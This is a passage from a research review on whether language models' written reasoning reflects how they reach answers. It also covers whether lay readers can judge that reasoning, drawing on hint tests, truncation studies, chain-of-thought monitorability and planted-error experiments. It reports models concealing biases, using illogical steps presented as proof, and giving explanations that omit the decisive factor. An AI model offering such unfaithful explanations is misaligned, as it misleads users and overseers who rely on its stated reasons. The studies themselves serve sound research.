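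Up to 13% of pairs showed a systematic contradiction of this kind. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, the figure was only 0.04%, or two pairs. This is the model that acknowledged hints just a quarter of the time, but the results don't conflict. The hint test looks only at cases in which something has already swayed the answer, while Arcuschin and colleagues counted all pairs, and on most of them the model had no strong bias to conceal. (They also can't rule out that rewording a question makes a model recall different facts, though they found signs of the bias inside a model before it began to reason.)

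A model probably relies on its written reasoning when it couldn't otherwise get the answer, and much less when it could. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut off the end of reasoning traces or inserted mistakes, and then let the model answer. According to Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an article from a Canadian AI institute, accuracy dropped sharply on difficult tests but changed very little on easy ones, even when the researchers removed the whole trace. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) similarly reports that corrupting the reasoning of 14 models on four sets of medical questions left the typical model's accuracy roughly unchanged.

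This would also fit the finding in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), a study of clinical advice, that correct answers often had less faithful explanations than incorrect ones. A doctor therefore can't assume that a model's stated reasons are the real ones just because its answers are usually correct.

### Can readers tell which steps mattered?

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether 80 people with university degrees could identify which earlier sentence in a model's reasoning had influenced a later one. The researchers took traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had written for school maths problems, deleted one earlier sentence at a time, and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If its meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it. Participants saw the trace up to the later sentence, with four earlier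 sentences marked, and had to pick the one whose removal had changed the later sentence's meaning. They also saw how the later sentence would begin without that one.

Participants answered 29.0% of the questions correctly on average, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, and the best reached 48%. A scientific background, experience with AI and extra time made no measurable difference. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half the participants agreed on an answer, but that answer was right only 40% of the time. Participants did better on DeepSeek-R1's traces (37.8%) than on Qwen-3's (20.9%).

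One question shows why the task was so hard. A runner does three sprints of 60 metres, three times a week, and the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The earlier sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step". Without it, the model went on to plan its approach instead. Deleting the earlier sentence that gives the length of a sprint, an obvious choice, changed nothing because the problem itself still gave the length. The participants may have understood which facts supported which conclusions, but they couldn't predict how the model would continue its text. The study didn't examine which steps had decided the final answer.

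Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, did ask about the final answer, but their readers were language models. They measured a step's importance by stopping the trace just before it and just after it, and having the model finish 50 times from each point:

importance = P(same final answer, with the step) − P(same final answer, before the step)

In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first remark did not change the probability that the model would reach its eventual answer. The second looked much the same but uncovered a wrong sign, and it raised that probability from about 52% to 94%. In the main test, only about 2% of steps moved the probability by more than 10 percentage points.

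The best untrained judge scored about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Training on examples helped, mostly with traces that ended in a wrong answer. When trained judges picked the 0.5% of steps they rated most important, 55–60% of their picks were correct in those traces, compared with only 8–16% in traces that ended in a right answer. Du and colleagues suggest that obvious mistakes may be easier to spot than the steps behind a success. The displayed reasoning may therefore be more useful for finding errors than for learning how a model succeeds, although whether people notice planted errors is a separate question.

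Du and colleagues also apply this measure to the hint test. Without a hint, 58% of a small model's responses to 100 moral questions contained at least one important step. The share fell to 15% when the model was given a hint, because the hint had usually determined the answer before the reasoning began.

### When a valid argument is enough

A proof is just as good if the model wrote it after settling on the answer, because the conclusion is true whenever the starting points are true and every step follows from the ones before it. Du and colleagues give a related example from logic. A strong model may be certain to evaluate an expression correctly, so that no single step changes its chance of success, yet the argument still needs each step. A reader can therefore be right that the argument needs a step but wrong to think the model needed it to reach the answer.

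The displayed argument has to be complete for a reader to check it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) defines a useful standard called coverage. The written steps have full coverage if someone with the user's expertise could get from them to the answer without adding any substantial step of their own. A competent reader can then check a calculation line by line. Such a check can also expose some unfaithful reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues found cases where models solving hard maths problems used a plainly illogical step to reach a correct conclusion and presented the result as proved. A mathematician can reject such a proof without knowing how the model found the answer.

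Checking the stated reasons doesn't settle whether a diagnosis is right, so the doctor also gives some weight to the AI's answer of "clot", since the AI has seen the whole record. How much weight the answer deserves depends on how the AI reached it. Suppose that after reading the referring doctor's letter and examining the leg, she puts the chance of a clot at 30%. If the AI answers "clot" for 80% of patients who have one and 20% of those who don't, and its errors are unrelated to what she already knows, its answer should raise her estimate to about 63%. If the AI only repeats the guess in the letter, her estimate should stay at 30%, because she has already taken that guess into account.

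She could delete "possible clot" from the letter and ask again a few times. If the answer changes, it probably depended on those words, which the explanation didn't tell her. If it doesn't change, the answer probably doesn't depend on them, but this wouldn't show that the listed signs produced it. She also has to suspect the right words, and a scan or a long record may contain a cue that nobody thinks to remove.

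Validity is also not enough for predicting what a model will do in the next case. Here the evidence is more favourable to explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, took 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differed in one or two features. Other language models saw how a model had answered the first case and predicted its answer to the second, with and without its explanation. The measure was the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

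gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

The gain was between 11% and 37% for the 18 models tested, and results were similar when reasoning traces replaced the explanations written for users. A model's own explanations also helped more than those another model wrote for the same answer. So a model's explanations contain information about how it decides, even if they sometimes omit a decisive factor. It is unknown whether people could use that information as well as the language models did.

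However, 5–15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on, and its explanation cited the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. A reader who found the principle a reasonable argument for the first choice would still have predicted the second one wrongly.

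## Experiments in which lay people see a language model's reasoning

An explanation could help someone decide whether to accept a model's answer even if it misdescribes how the model reached that answer. To test this, researchers give lay people questions that most of them can't answer, show them a language model's answer, and vary what else appears on the screen. The results conflict, and some published conclusions don't fit the data.

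### Accepting more answers or choosing better

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited high-school graduates because they wanted readers who could follow an explanation but couldn't check the answer themselves. They showed them maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam of the Indian Institutes of Technology. Each participant saw eight problems with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged to be right or wrong.

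There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer. The others also saw R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a post-hoc justification of the answer, or a post-hoc text with arguments for and against it. Other models wrote the summaries and the post-hoc texts. The acceptance rates also give d′, the measure of how well people tell right answers from wrong ones:

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ |
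|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| One-sided justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided justifications are "persuasive but not informative", and that only the two-sided text helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support this for traces. Readers of the traces accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more of the wrong ones. They judged 60.5% of the answers correctly, compared with 60.4% for readers of the two-sided text and 53.1% for people who saw only the answer. The conclusion fits the one-sided justification a little better, because that text increased acceptance of wrong answers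 by four points, but it also increased acceptance of right answers by 14.

The paper's main measure, "false trust", is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was 47.3% for people who saw no explanation and between 40.9% and 43.9% for the other four groups. Palod and colleagues suggest that people who saw only the answer knew too little to judge it. But they assigned participants to groups at random, so the other groups should have known just as little.

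Readers of the two-sided text accepted fewer answers, both right and wrong, than readers of the trace. This is an advantage if accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one. But if the AI were right 80% of the time and people accepted answers at the same rates as in the experiment, readers of the trace would judge about 69% of answers correctly and readers of the two-sided text about 65%.

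All of these comparisons are very uncertain because the groups were small. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements, so each d′ has a margin of error of nearly ±0.4. The true margin is probably wider, since each person contributed eight judgements. The trace's advantage over the bare answer is 0.42, with a margin of about ±0.5, and the advantage of the two-sided text is no more certain. In one of the paper's statistical models, the two-sided text led to significantly more correct judgements than the answer alone, but a simple comparison of the percentages gives a difference of 7 points, with a range from −3 to +17. The data are compatible with traces and two-sided texts helping equally, and with neither helping much.

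Participants also said whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided justifications and only 57% of the traces, even though the justifications came from a model that hadn't produced the answers. The published percentages make it possible to work out how these opinions went with acceptance. When people called a trace helpful, they accepted about 89% of the right answers and 84% of the wrong ones. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted about 53% and 22%. So people seem to have benefited mostly from traces that failed to convince them. (They answered both questions on the same screen, though, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already decided that the answer was wrong.)

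In one printed example, R1's trace for an integral includes a doubt about whether a rule it has just used is always valid, followed by a derivation that confirms the rule. The summary states the rule but leaves out the doubt and the derivation. The answer was right in this case, but a reader might learn something from a trace in which such a doubt is never resolved.

### Explanations compared with sources

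Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran a larger experiment with 308 people. Each participant answered eight factual questions that had two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. They got advice from a fictitious AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Some of its answers came with a one-paragraph explanation, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither.

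| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

A negative d′ means that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This happened because the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answer usually seemed more plausible.

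Kim and colleagues' data support their conclusion that explanations increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers (11 points) than for wrong ones (5 points), but the change in d′ is well within the margin of error. Participants also rated, on a seven-point scale, how well each response justified its answer. Responses with an explanation and no sources averaged 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Explanations also made people much less inclined to ask a follow-up question. For right answers without sources, the share who would have asked one fell from 71% to 28%.

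These explanations were unlikely to help people choose, because the researchers had asked ChatGPT to explain why the correct answer was correct and, separately, why the incorrect answer was correct. ChatGPT therefore produced the best case it could for each answer, much as a researcher had done for the law-school questions in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. Kim and colleagues note that the explanations resembled what ChatGPT writes when simply asked the question. But an explanation written to defend a wrong answer may contain fewer clues to the error than one from a model that reached the answer by mistake.

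Sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Adding them to a bare answer raised acceptance of right answers by 6 percentage points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10, improving d′ by about 0.49 (margin of error about 0.3). The sources were real and mostly accurate, which isn't always true of the links that chatbots provide. Adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of wrong answers from 68% to 77%.

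Participants clicked on a source in about a quarter of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 never clicked on one. When the AI was wrong, those who clicked ended up with the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't click and about 20% for people without sources. Careful people may be more likely to click, so opening a link may not have caused the whole difference. Kim and colleagues also watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT. These participants opened sources far more often, in 64% of cases, possibly because being observed made them more diligent.

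Some of the explanations contradicted themselves. The incorrect response to the Brazil question is yes, but its explanation gives populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Another response includes the claim that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs do, but gives figures of 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations.

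Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that pointing out contradictions could reduce overreliance. The comparison is weak because only three of the twelve questions had contradictory explanations, and people may have been more sceptical of the wrong answers to those questions anyway. It is also discouraging that participants still accepted more than two-thirds of the answers, even though checking these explanations took no special knowledge and at most some simple arithmetic.

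### When the reader knows something the AI doesn't

In both of these experiments, the reader generally knew less than the model. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) instead studied people with private knowledge. In the experiment, 752 online participants acted as hiring managers. Each candidate had scores from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. A formula determined whether hiring the candidate was the right decision, giving the most weight to personality (1.5), followed by experience (1.2) and education (1).

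Participants learned from ten past hiring decisions, then judged 20 candidates without seeing their personality scores and another 20 with the scores. The AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro, never had the personality scores, and the researchers told participants so before the second set. For each candidate, participants made an initial decision, saw the AI's recommendation, and made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents for every correct decision, initial or final, but didn't find out during the task which ones were correct. One group saw only the recommendation, another saw it with one paragraph of reasoning, and a third saw it with three paragraphs.

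| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, without personality scores | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, with personality scores | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from having the scores (percentage points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

When people had information the AI lacked, every group agreed with the AI less and made much more accurate decisions. But among those who saw reasoning, agreement fell less and accuracy improved less. Chen and colleagues conclude that displaying reasoning makes people use their private knowledge less. Asking people to decide before they saw the advice didn't prevent this, and neither did telling them what information the AI lacked.

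A smaller gain doesn't necessarily mean worse final decisions, because a group can also gain less by starting from a higher level. Chen and colleagues say that reasoning modestly improved accuracy while participants and the AI had the same information, which is what one would expect if it made people agree more with an AI that was better than they were. The shortfall in the gain therefore has two parts:

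shortfall = accuracy lost with the scores + accuracy gained without them

The shortfall was 2.0 points for brief reasoning and 3.2 for extensive reasoning. The paper gives the underlying accuracies only in a chart, but the agreement rates limit how much of the shortfall higher starting accuracy could explain. Without the personality scores, brief reasoning raised agreement by 1.3 points and extensive reasoning by 2.0. Each extra agreement can correct at most one decision, so accuracy can't have risen by more than this unless people also became better at spotting bad advice. If they didn't, higher starting accuracy would explain less than two-thirds of the shortfall in either group.

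The actual share is probably much smaller, because some of the extra agreement must have been with bad advice. If two-thirds of it was with good advice, accuracy rose by a third of the increase in agreement, and the higher starting accuracy explains about a fifth of the shortfall. The remaining loss would be about 1.6 points with brief reasoning and 2.5 with extensive reasoning. The crowding out therefore seems real but modest. Participants who saw extensive reasoning still got more than four-fifths of the benefit the other group got from knowing the personality scores.

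We can also learn less about reasoning traces from this experiment than its title suggests. Chen and colleagues describe a model's reasoning as naturally containing signs of uncertainty and not designed to persuade. But Gemini's raw reasoning was too long to show, so they had a model rewrite it. For the extensive version, they asked for three reasons supporting the final decision, written in the first person as if the author were still working it out. For the brief version, they ruled out endings such as "difficult to decide". In one of the resulting texts, the reason given for not hiring a candidate is that the company had once rejected someone with the same experience and a better education. These texts are one-sided justifications in the style of a trace, with most of the doubts removed. Commercial summaries may well have a similar effect, but the experiment can't show what effect a full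 trace would have had.

The doctor who knows about her patient's cyst is in much the same position as these participants. Even if every reason on the AI's list is correct, the list may lead her to give too little weight to the cyst, which the AI didn't know about. She has training that the participants lacked, but she has no formula for how much the cyst should count.

### More trust without better answers

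Summaries also made people think better of the AI in *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026). In this experiment, 559 people worked on ten LSAT-style logic problems with a chatbot beside the questions. They had to consult the chatbot at least once per problem and could ask it as many further questions as they liked. The researchers chose problems on which the models they used scored five out of ten.

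| | Problems solved (of 10) | Trust in the AI (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, answer only | 6.18 | 3.61 |
| GPT-5, answer with summary | 6.11 | 3.83 |
| gpt-oss-20b, full trace before the answer | 5.46 | 3.80 |

The two GPT-5 groups differed only in the summary, which raised trust and made the chatbot more enjoyable to use but didn't improve performance. Each group had nearly 190 people, so the margin of error is narrow enough to rule out an improvement of more than about 0.25 problems out of ten.

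Participants had little reason to study the summaries closely. The researchers promised them a bonus for correctly guessing how many problems they had solved, not for solving more of them. On Vasconcelos and colleagues' account of overreliance as a choice, people check less when a right answer brings them no reward, so a larger payoff for accuracy might have led to a different result. (The guesses were poor anyway. All three groups thought they had solved about eight.)

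Fernandes and colleagues also conclude that full traces impaired performance, but the evidence for this is much weaker. GPT-5's full traces aren't available, so the full-trace group used a different model, the small open-weight gpt-oss-20b. That model's answer also stayed hidden until the participant pressed a button. The loss of 0.7 problems could therefore be due to the trace, the model, the hidden answer or some combination. The researchers acknowledge this, but argue that hiding the answer should have encouraged people to think for themselves, so the true harm would be even greater. They may be right, but matching the two models' scores on the ten problems doesn't make them equally good at answering follow-up questions, and participants could ask as many as they wanted.

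The scores also don't show whether the full-trace group accepted more wrong answers or rejected more right ones, because the researchers don't report the two separately. Participants' comments suggest that this group may have relied more on the chatbot. About 35% of those who saw full traces described mainly taking the chatbot's answers, compared with 28% of those who saw summaries. About 21% of the full-trace group described working out their own answer before comparing it with the chatbot's, compared with 29% of the summary group. Others found the traces a burden, and one participant asked the chatbot to "dumb it down".

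Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, measured a similar effect on people's confidence. They gave 27 master's students visual puzzles in which they had to work out the missing panel in a pattern. The students answered alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing either a heatmap or a text by Claude 3.7 Sonnet as an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer and stayed about the same, at 48.8%, after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed after the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after the explanation.

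In a larger experiment with the same kind of puzzle, 100 students worked in five groups of 20. The group without AI solved 24.6% of the puzzles, and the four groups with AI solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. No form of explanation helped significantly more than the AI's answer alone. The students who saw Claude's explanations corrected only 16% of its wrong answers, the lowest rate of any group, but the differences in this rate between groups could have been due to chance.

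### An experiment in which readers beat the model

Cohen and colleagues then found the opposite with LSAT questions. They gave 80 students ten four-option questions and ChatGPT-5's answers, six of which were right. One group of 20 saw only the AI's answers, and the others also saw an explanation by the model, an explanation by a human expert, or the model's stated probability for each option.

| | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
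|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students who saw the model's explanations were the only group to do better than the AI's 60%. They followed more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, and greater willingness to accept advice can't explain both. Correcting an answer meant rejecting it and picking the right one of the other three options, so the exact d′ is unknown. But these students accepted at most 52.5% of the wrong answers, so their d′ was at least 1.2, about twice the best value in the exam-problem experiment.

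This group outperformed the answer-only group by 24 points, 16 from following the AI's right answers more often and 8 from correcting its wrong ones more often. The answer-only group rejected more than a third of the AI's right answers and would have scored higher by accepting every answer.

The groups are again small, and each correction rate comes from only 20 people and four questions. The paper also reports the same test statistic for the differences in correction rates as for the differences in accuracy, which is probably a copying error, so it's unclear how strong the evidence on corrections is. The difference in accuracy is large enough that it's unlikely to be due to chance. But nobody answered these questions without AI, so the study can't show how much better the students did with AI than they would have done without it.

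Cohen and colleagues suggest that explanations work better for verbal problems than for visual ones because readers don't have to translate words into shapes. That can't fully explain the difference, since the GPT-5 summaries in the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues also dealt with verbal logic problems and didn't help. Which options the explanations covered may matter more. For the visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues asked Claude to explain the option it thought best, but for the LSAT questions they asked ChatGPT for a sentence or two on every option and how it related to the argument. Students who doubted the AI's choice could therefore read about the alternatives, which may have helped them find the right answer as well as reject the wrong one.

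### What could separate the helpful cases from the harmful ones

These experiments differ in so many ways that comparing them can only suggest what matters. One factor may be whether the explanation for a wrong answer comes from an attempt to solve the problem or from a request to defend the answer. DeepSeek-R1's traces record its attempts at the exam problems, and people who read them accepted more right answers without accepting more wrong ones. The explanations in the trivia and hiring experiments had to support a given answer, and they increased agreement whether or not the answer was right. The one-sided justifications of the exam answers fit this pattern less well, since people who read them had nearly as high a d′ as people who read the traces. The groups were too small for that comparison to show whether the source of the explanation matters.

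Readers respond to flaws in reasoning, at least when the flaws are obvious. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed 68 people answers to simple factual questions, with reasoning that was either sound or contained a planted error. Participants accepted 94% of the answers with sound reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning. A closing sentence about the AI's confidence in its reasoning had at least as large an effect. Participants accepted 96% of the answers when this sentence expressed certainty and 84% when it expressed doubt, although the confidence expressed was unrelated to whether the reasoning was sound.

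But the lower acceptance of flawed reasoning may not be an improvement. In the example Sun and colleagues print, the flawed version places Miami in California but still correctly concludes that it isn't on the West Coast. Anyone who rejected the answer because of the error would have been wrong. Every participant saw or could open some reasoning, so the experiment can't show whether having it was better than having none.

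Whether an explanation helps also depends on how much people would have relied on the AI without it, and on how much they know that the AI doesn't. An explanation that mostly makes people accept more advice helps those who were rejecting good advice. If explanations always raised acceptance as much as they did in the trivia experiment, they would lead to more correct decisions overall whenever the AI was right more than about 30% of the time. For the one-sided justifications of exam answers, the threshold would be about 22%. Most systems that people consult are far more accurate than that, although the extra errors people accept may be serious.

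In the hiring experiment, by contrast, the AI's advice was worst where participants had reason to disagree with it. Once people knew the personality scores, seeing the AI's reasoning raised their agreement with its advice by about four points. Their accuracy fell, which suggests that most of this extra agreement was with bad advice. The AI's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether an explanation will help, which depends on how often the AI is right in the cases where the explanation changes someone's mind.

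A more direct test would show the same wrong answers to three similar groups of readers. One group would also see the model's own failed attempt, another an argument written to defend the answer, and the third a comparison of all the options. If only the argument defending the answer made readers more likely to accept errors, the problem would come from how the text was produced rather than from showing people reasoning.

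## Experiments in which people look for errors in the reasoning itself

People can correctly accept or reject an AI's answer without judging its reasoning, because they may already know the answer or may trust AI in general. To test their judgement of reasoning more directly, researchers insert one mistake into a reasoning trace they know is sound, then ask readers whether the trace contains an error and, if so, in which step. They can then measure the detection rate (the share of flawed traces that readers flag), the false-alarm rate (the share of sound traces that readers flag) and localization (how often readers pick the right step).

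Detection rates mean little without false alarms, since a reader who calls every trace flawed detects every error. Localization is harder to fake. A reader who knows that an answer is wrong can flag the trace without reading it, but still has only a one-in-five chance of guessing the wrong step out of five. Unlike an accept-or-reject task, the method also gives credit to a reader who objects to a false step on the way to a right answer. (Finding the false step is a different task from finding the steps that influenced the model.)

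### What a reader needs to catch a mistake

Take an invented problem. A baker puts a dozen rolls on each of 6 trays. A quarter of the rolls burn, and she packs the rest in bags of 9. How many bags does she fill? A sound trace would be:

1. A dozen is 12, so there are 6 × 12 = 72 rolls.
2. A quarter of 72 is 18, so 18 rolls burn.
3. That leaves 72 − 18 = 54 rolls.
4. 54 ÷ 9 = 6, so she fills 6 bags.

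An experimenter could spoil it in several ways and carry the mistake through to the end:

| Planted error | What the trace contains | Answer | What the reader needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | "72 − 18 = 63" | 7 | Arithmetic |
| Wrong premise about the question | "Half of the rolls burn" | 4 | A look back at the question |
| Wrong premise about the world | "A dozen is 10" | 5 | Knowledge of what a dozen is |
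| Missing step | Nothing about burnt rolls | 8 | An idea of what a full solution contains |

A reader can catch the wrong calculation without having seen the question, because it is false by itself. To catch the wrong premises, the reader has to compare them with something outside the trace. When a step is missing, every remaining line is true (there are 72 rolls, and 72 ÷ 9 is 8), so the reader has to notice that the solution never used the burnt quarter.

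The baker's question mentions the burnt rolls, so a reader can notice that the reasoning leaves them out. An argument for a blood clot that never considers a burst cyst also contains no false line, but nothing the patient can see suggests a cyst. Only someone who already knows that a cyst can cause the same signs would notice the gap.

### Missing steps, verdicts and tone

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested 800 online workers and found that missing steps were the hardest errors to notice. Each worker saw a picture and a short description of a social situation, an AI's step-by-step reasoning about it, and its verdict on whether the conduct was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound, and the rest had a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. The verdict matched the label in a published set of moral scenarios half the time. Each worker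 judged only one case, so nobody could learn from earlier ones.

| Reasoning | Flagged, all cases | Flagged, verdict matched the label | Flagged, verdict contradicted the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 51% | 78% |

People were about twice as good at telling contradictions (d′ = 1.5) and invented details (1.4) from sound reasoning as they were at telling missing steps from it (0.75). Park and colleagues acknowledge that some of the missed omissions may not be failures, because readers may have thought the step too obvious to state. For example, the argument that a man should give up his seat because the woman beside him is pregnant leaves out a premise about what people owe to pregnant strangers, but few readers would call that an error.

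AI models also missed omissions more often than other errors, and how many they missed depended on the instructions. An AI judge found 31% of the omissions when it was asked a general question about errors and 79% when the instructions described each type of error, with a 20% false-alarm rate in both cases. When it was instructed to look for missing premises, it found 90% but also flagged half of the sound reasoning. People might also find more omissions if someone told them what to look for, though perhaps with a similar rise in false alarms.

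Workers who agreed with the verdict tended to trust the system (a correlation of 0.82) and to report fewer errors (−0.29). Park and colleagues describe this as trust that follows the outcome and not the quality of the reasoning. Their breakdown by verdict makes this look more like a change of threshold than like blindness to errors. When the verdict contradicted the label, people flagged more of the flawed reasoning, but they also flagged more of the sound reasoning. Their d′ for missing steps was about 0.6 in these cases, compared with about 1.2 when the verdict matched the label. So people with a verdict they probably liked objected less often, but they were no worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound, and may have been better. (Each of these percentages comes from roughly 100 people, so the difference in d′ is uncertain.)

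Some of this suspicion is also reasonable. If a conclusion is false, at least one premise or inference behind it must be wrong, so a reader who is sure a verdict is wrong has good grounds to suspect the argument. It's less clear how this applies in ethics, where the label only records what annotators thought.

The correlations can't show that agreement made people careless, because the workers answered the question about errors first, and finding an error may have lowered their agreement. Workers who missed a planted error trusted the system about as much as those who read sound reasoning (an average of 3.12 versus 3.23 out of 7), while those who caught one trusted it less (1.99).

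Park and colleagues also varied the tone by swapping in words such as "might" or "clearly". People flagged an error in 50.4% of cases with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording, while agreement and trust hardly changed. Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone makes people scrutinize reasoning less. But these percentages seem to include cases where the reasoning was sound, since the average for the three kinds of flawed reasoning alone is about 58%. Confident wording may therefore have prevented some false alarms as well as some detections. They report that the effect was largest for missing steps, which suggests that people missed at least some real errors because of the confident wording.

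### Length and layout

A contradiction should be easy to spot when it sits between the last step and the conclusion. That is where Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, put their planted errors. They gave 24 professionals 15 items adapted from a critical-thinking test, with GPT-5's analysis and its yes-or-no conclusion. In seven items they changed the conclusion and left the analysis intact. Participants often missed the change:

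| Length of the response | Rejected wrong responses (95% interval) | Accepted right responses (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13–42%) | 72% (53–85%) |
| Medium | 54% (36–71%) | 81% (72–88%) |
| Long | 31% (17–49%) | 80% (54–93%) |

Friedman and colleagues suggest that people may be best at finding errors in responses of medium length, but the evidence is weak. The responses ran from 42 to 150 words, so even the longest were short compared with a typical reasoning trace. The researchers also sorted the responses into three length groups afterwards instead of writing each one at three lengths. Only seven responses were wrong, an average of fewer than three per group, so one or two with easy errors could have produced the peak at medium length.

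The low detection rates are more interesting than the differences between lengths. Some participants saw the problem, and one wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". Others may have read the analysis without comparing it with the last line, or may have misjudged the item themselves and so agreed with the altered conclusion. Because nobody answered the items without AI, the results can't separate these explanations.

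Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence on presentation in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. They randomly assigned 125 undergraduates to one of four layouts for solutions to school maths problems. The layouts presented the same solution as plain text, as highlighted steps that the reader could click through, as lines of simplified computer code, or as a diagram with arrows between quantities. Each student judged ten solutions, nine of which contained a planted error of a different type.

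| Layout | Judged correctly | Identified the wrong step | Seconds per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Highlighted steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

The share of correct judgements is hard to interpret, since a student who pressed "incorrect" ten times would have scored 90% and beaten every group. With only one sound solution per student, the experiment says almost nothing about false alarms. The figures for the wrong step are more convincing, because suspicion alone doesn't tell a student which of four to seven steps to pick. All three interactive layouts did significantly better than plain text on this measure. The differences in time could be due to chance. (The paper gives the same overall test statistic for judgements, steps and time, which is probably a copying error, but the separate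 comparisons between layouts have their own figures.)

The experiment can't show which feature helped, because all three interactive layouts kept the problem beside the solution, summarized its numbers and gave each quantity its own colour. These features make it easier to look back at the problem, which readers must do to catch a wrong premise. If that is why the layouts helped, the result would fit Vasconcelos and colleagues' view that explanations work when they make checking easy. However, Zhou and colleagues found no significant difference between the layouts for any type of error, although each student saw only one error of each type, so they could have detected only large differences.

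### Do people prefer the formats that help them?

In that experiment, the layouts that worked better also got better ratings. Students were most satisfied with the diagram and least satisfied with plain text, although each saw only one layout. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) came to the opposite conclusion in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*. They showed 50 students GPT-5's reasoning on maths, factual and logic problems in six formats. For the error task, each student saw one problem in all six formats, only some of which contained a planted error. At the end, students chose the format they had found most helpful for evaluating AI output.

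| Format | Votes | Noticed an error | False alarms | Picked the right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, then solution | 13 | 23 of 24 | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 12 of 21 (57.1%) |
| Plain step-by-step text | 11 | 22 of 24 | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 21 of 22 (95.5%) |
| Series of smaller questions | 11 | 24 of 26 | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 19 of 21 (90.5%) |
| Template from similar problems | 7 | 26 of 27 | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 12 of 23 (52.2%) |
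| Direct answer | 3 | 25 of 26 | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 15 of 25 (60.0%) |
| Several attempts and a majority vote | 0 | 43 of 46 | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 30 of 41 (73.2%) |

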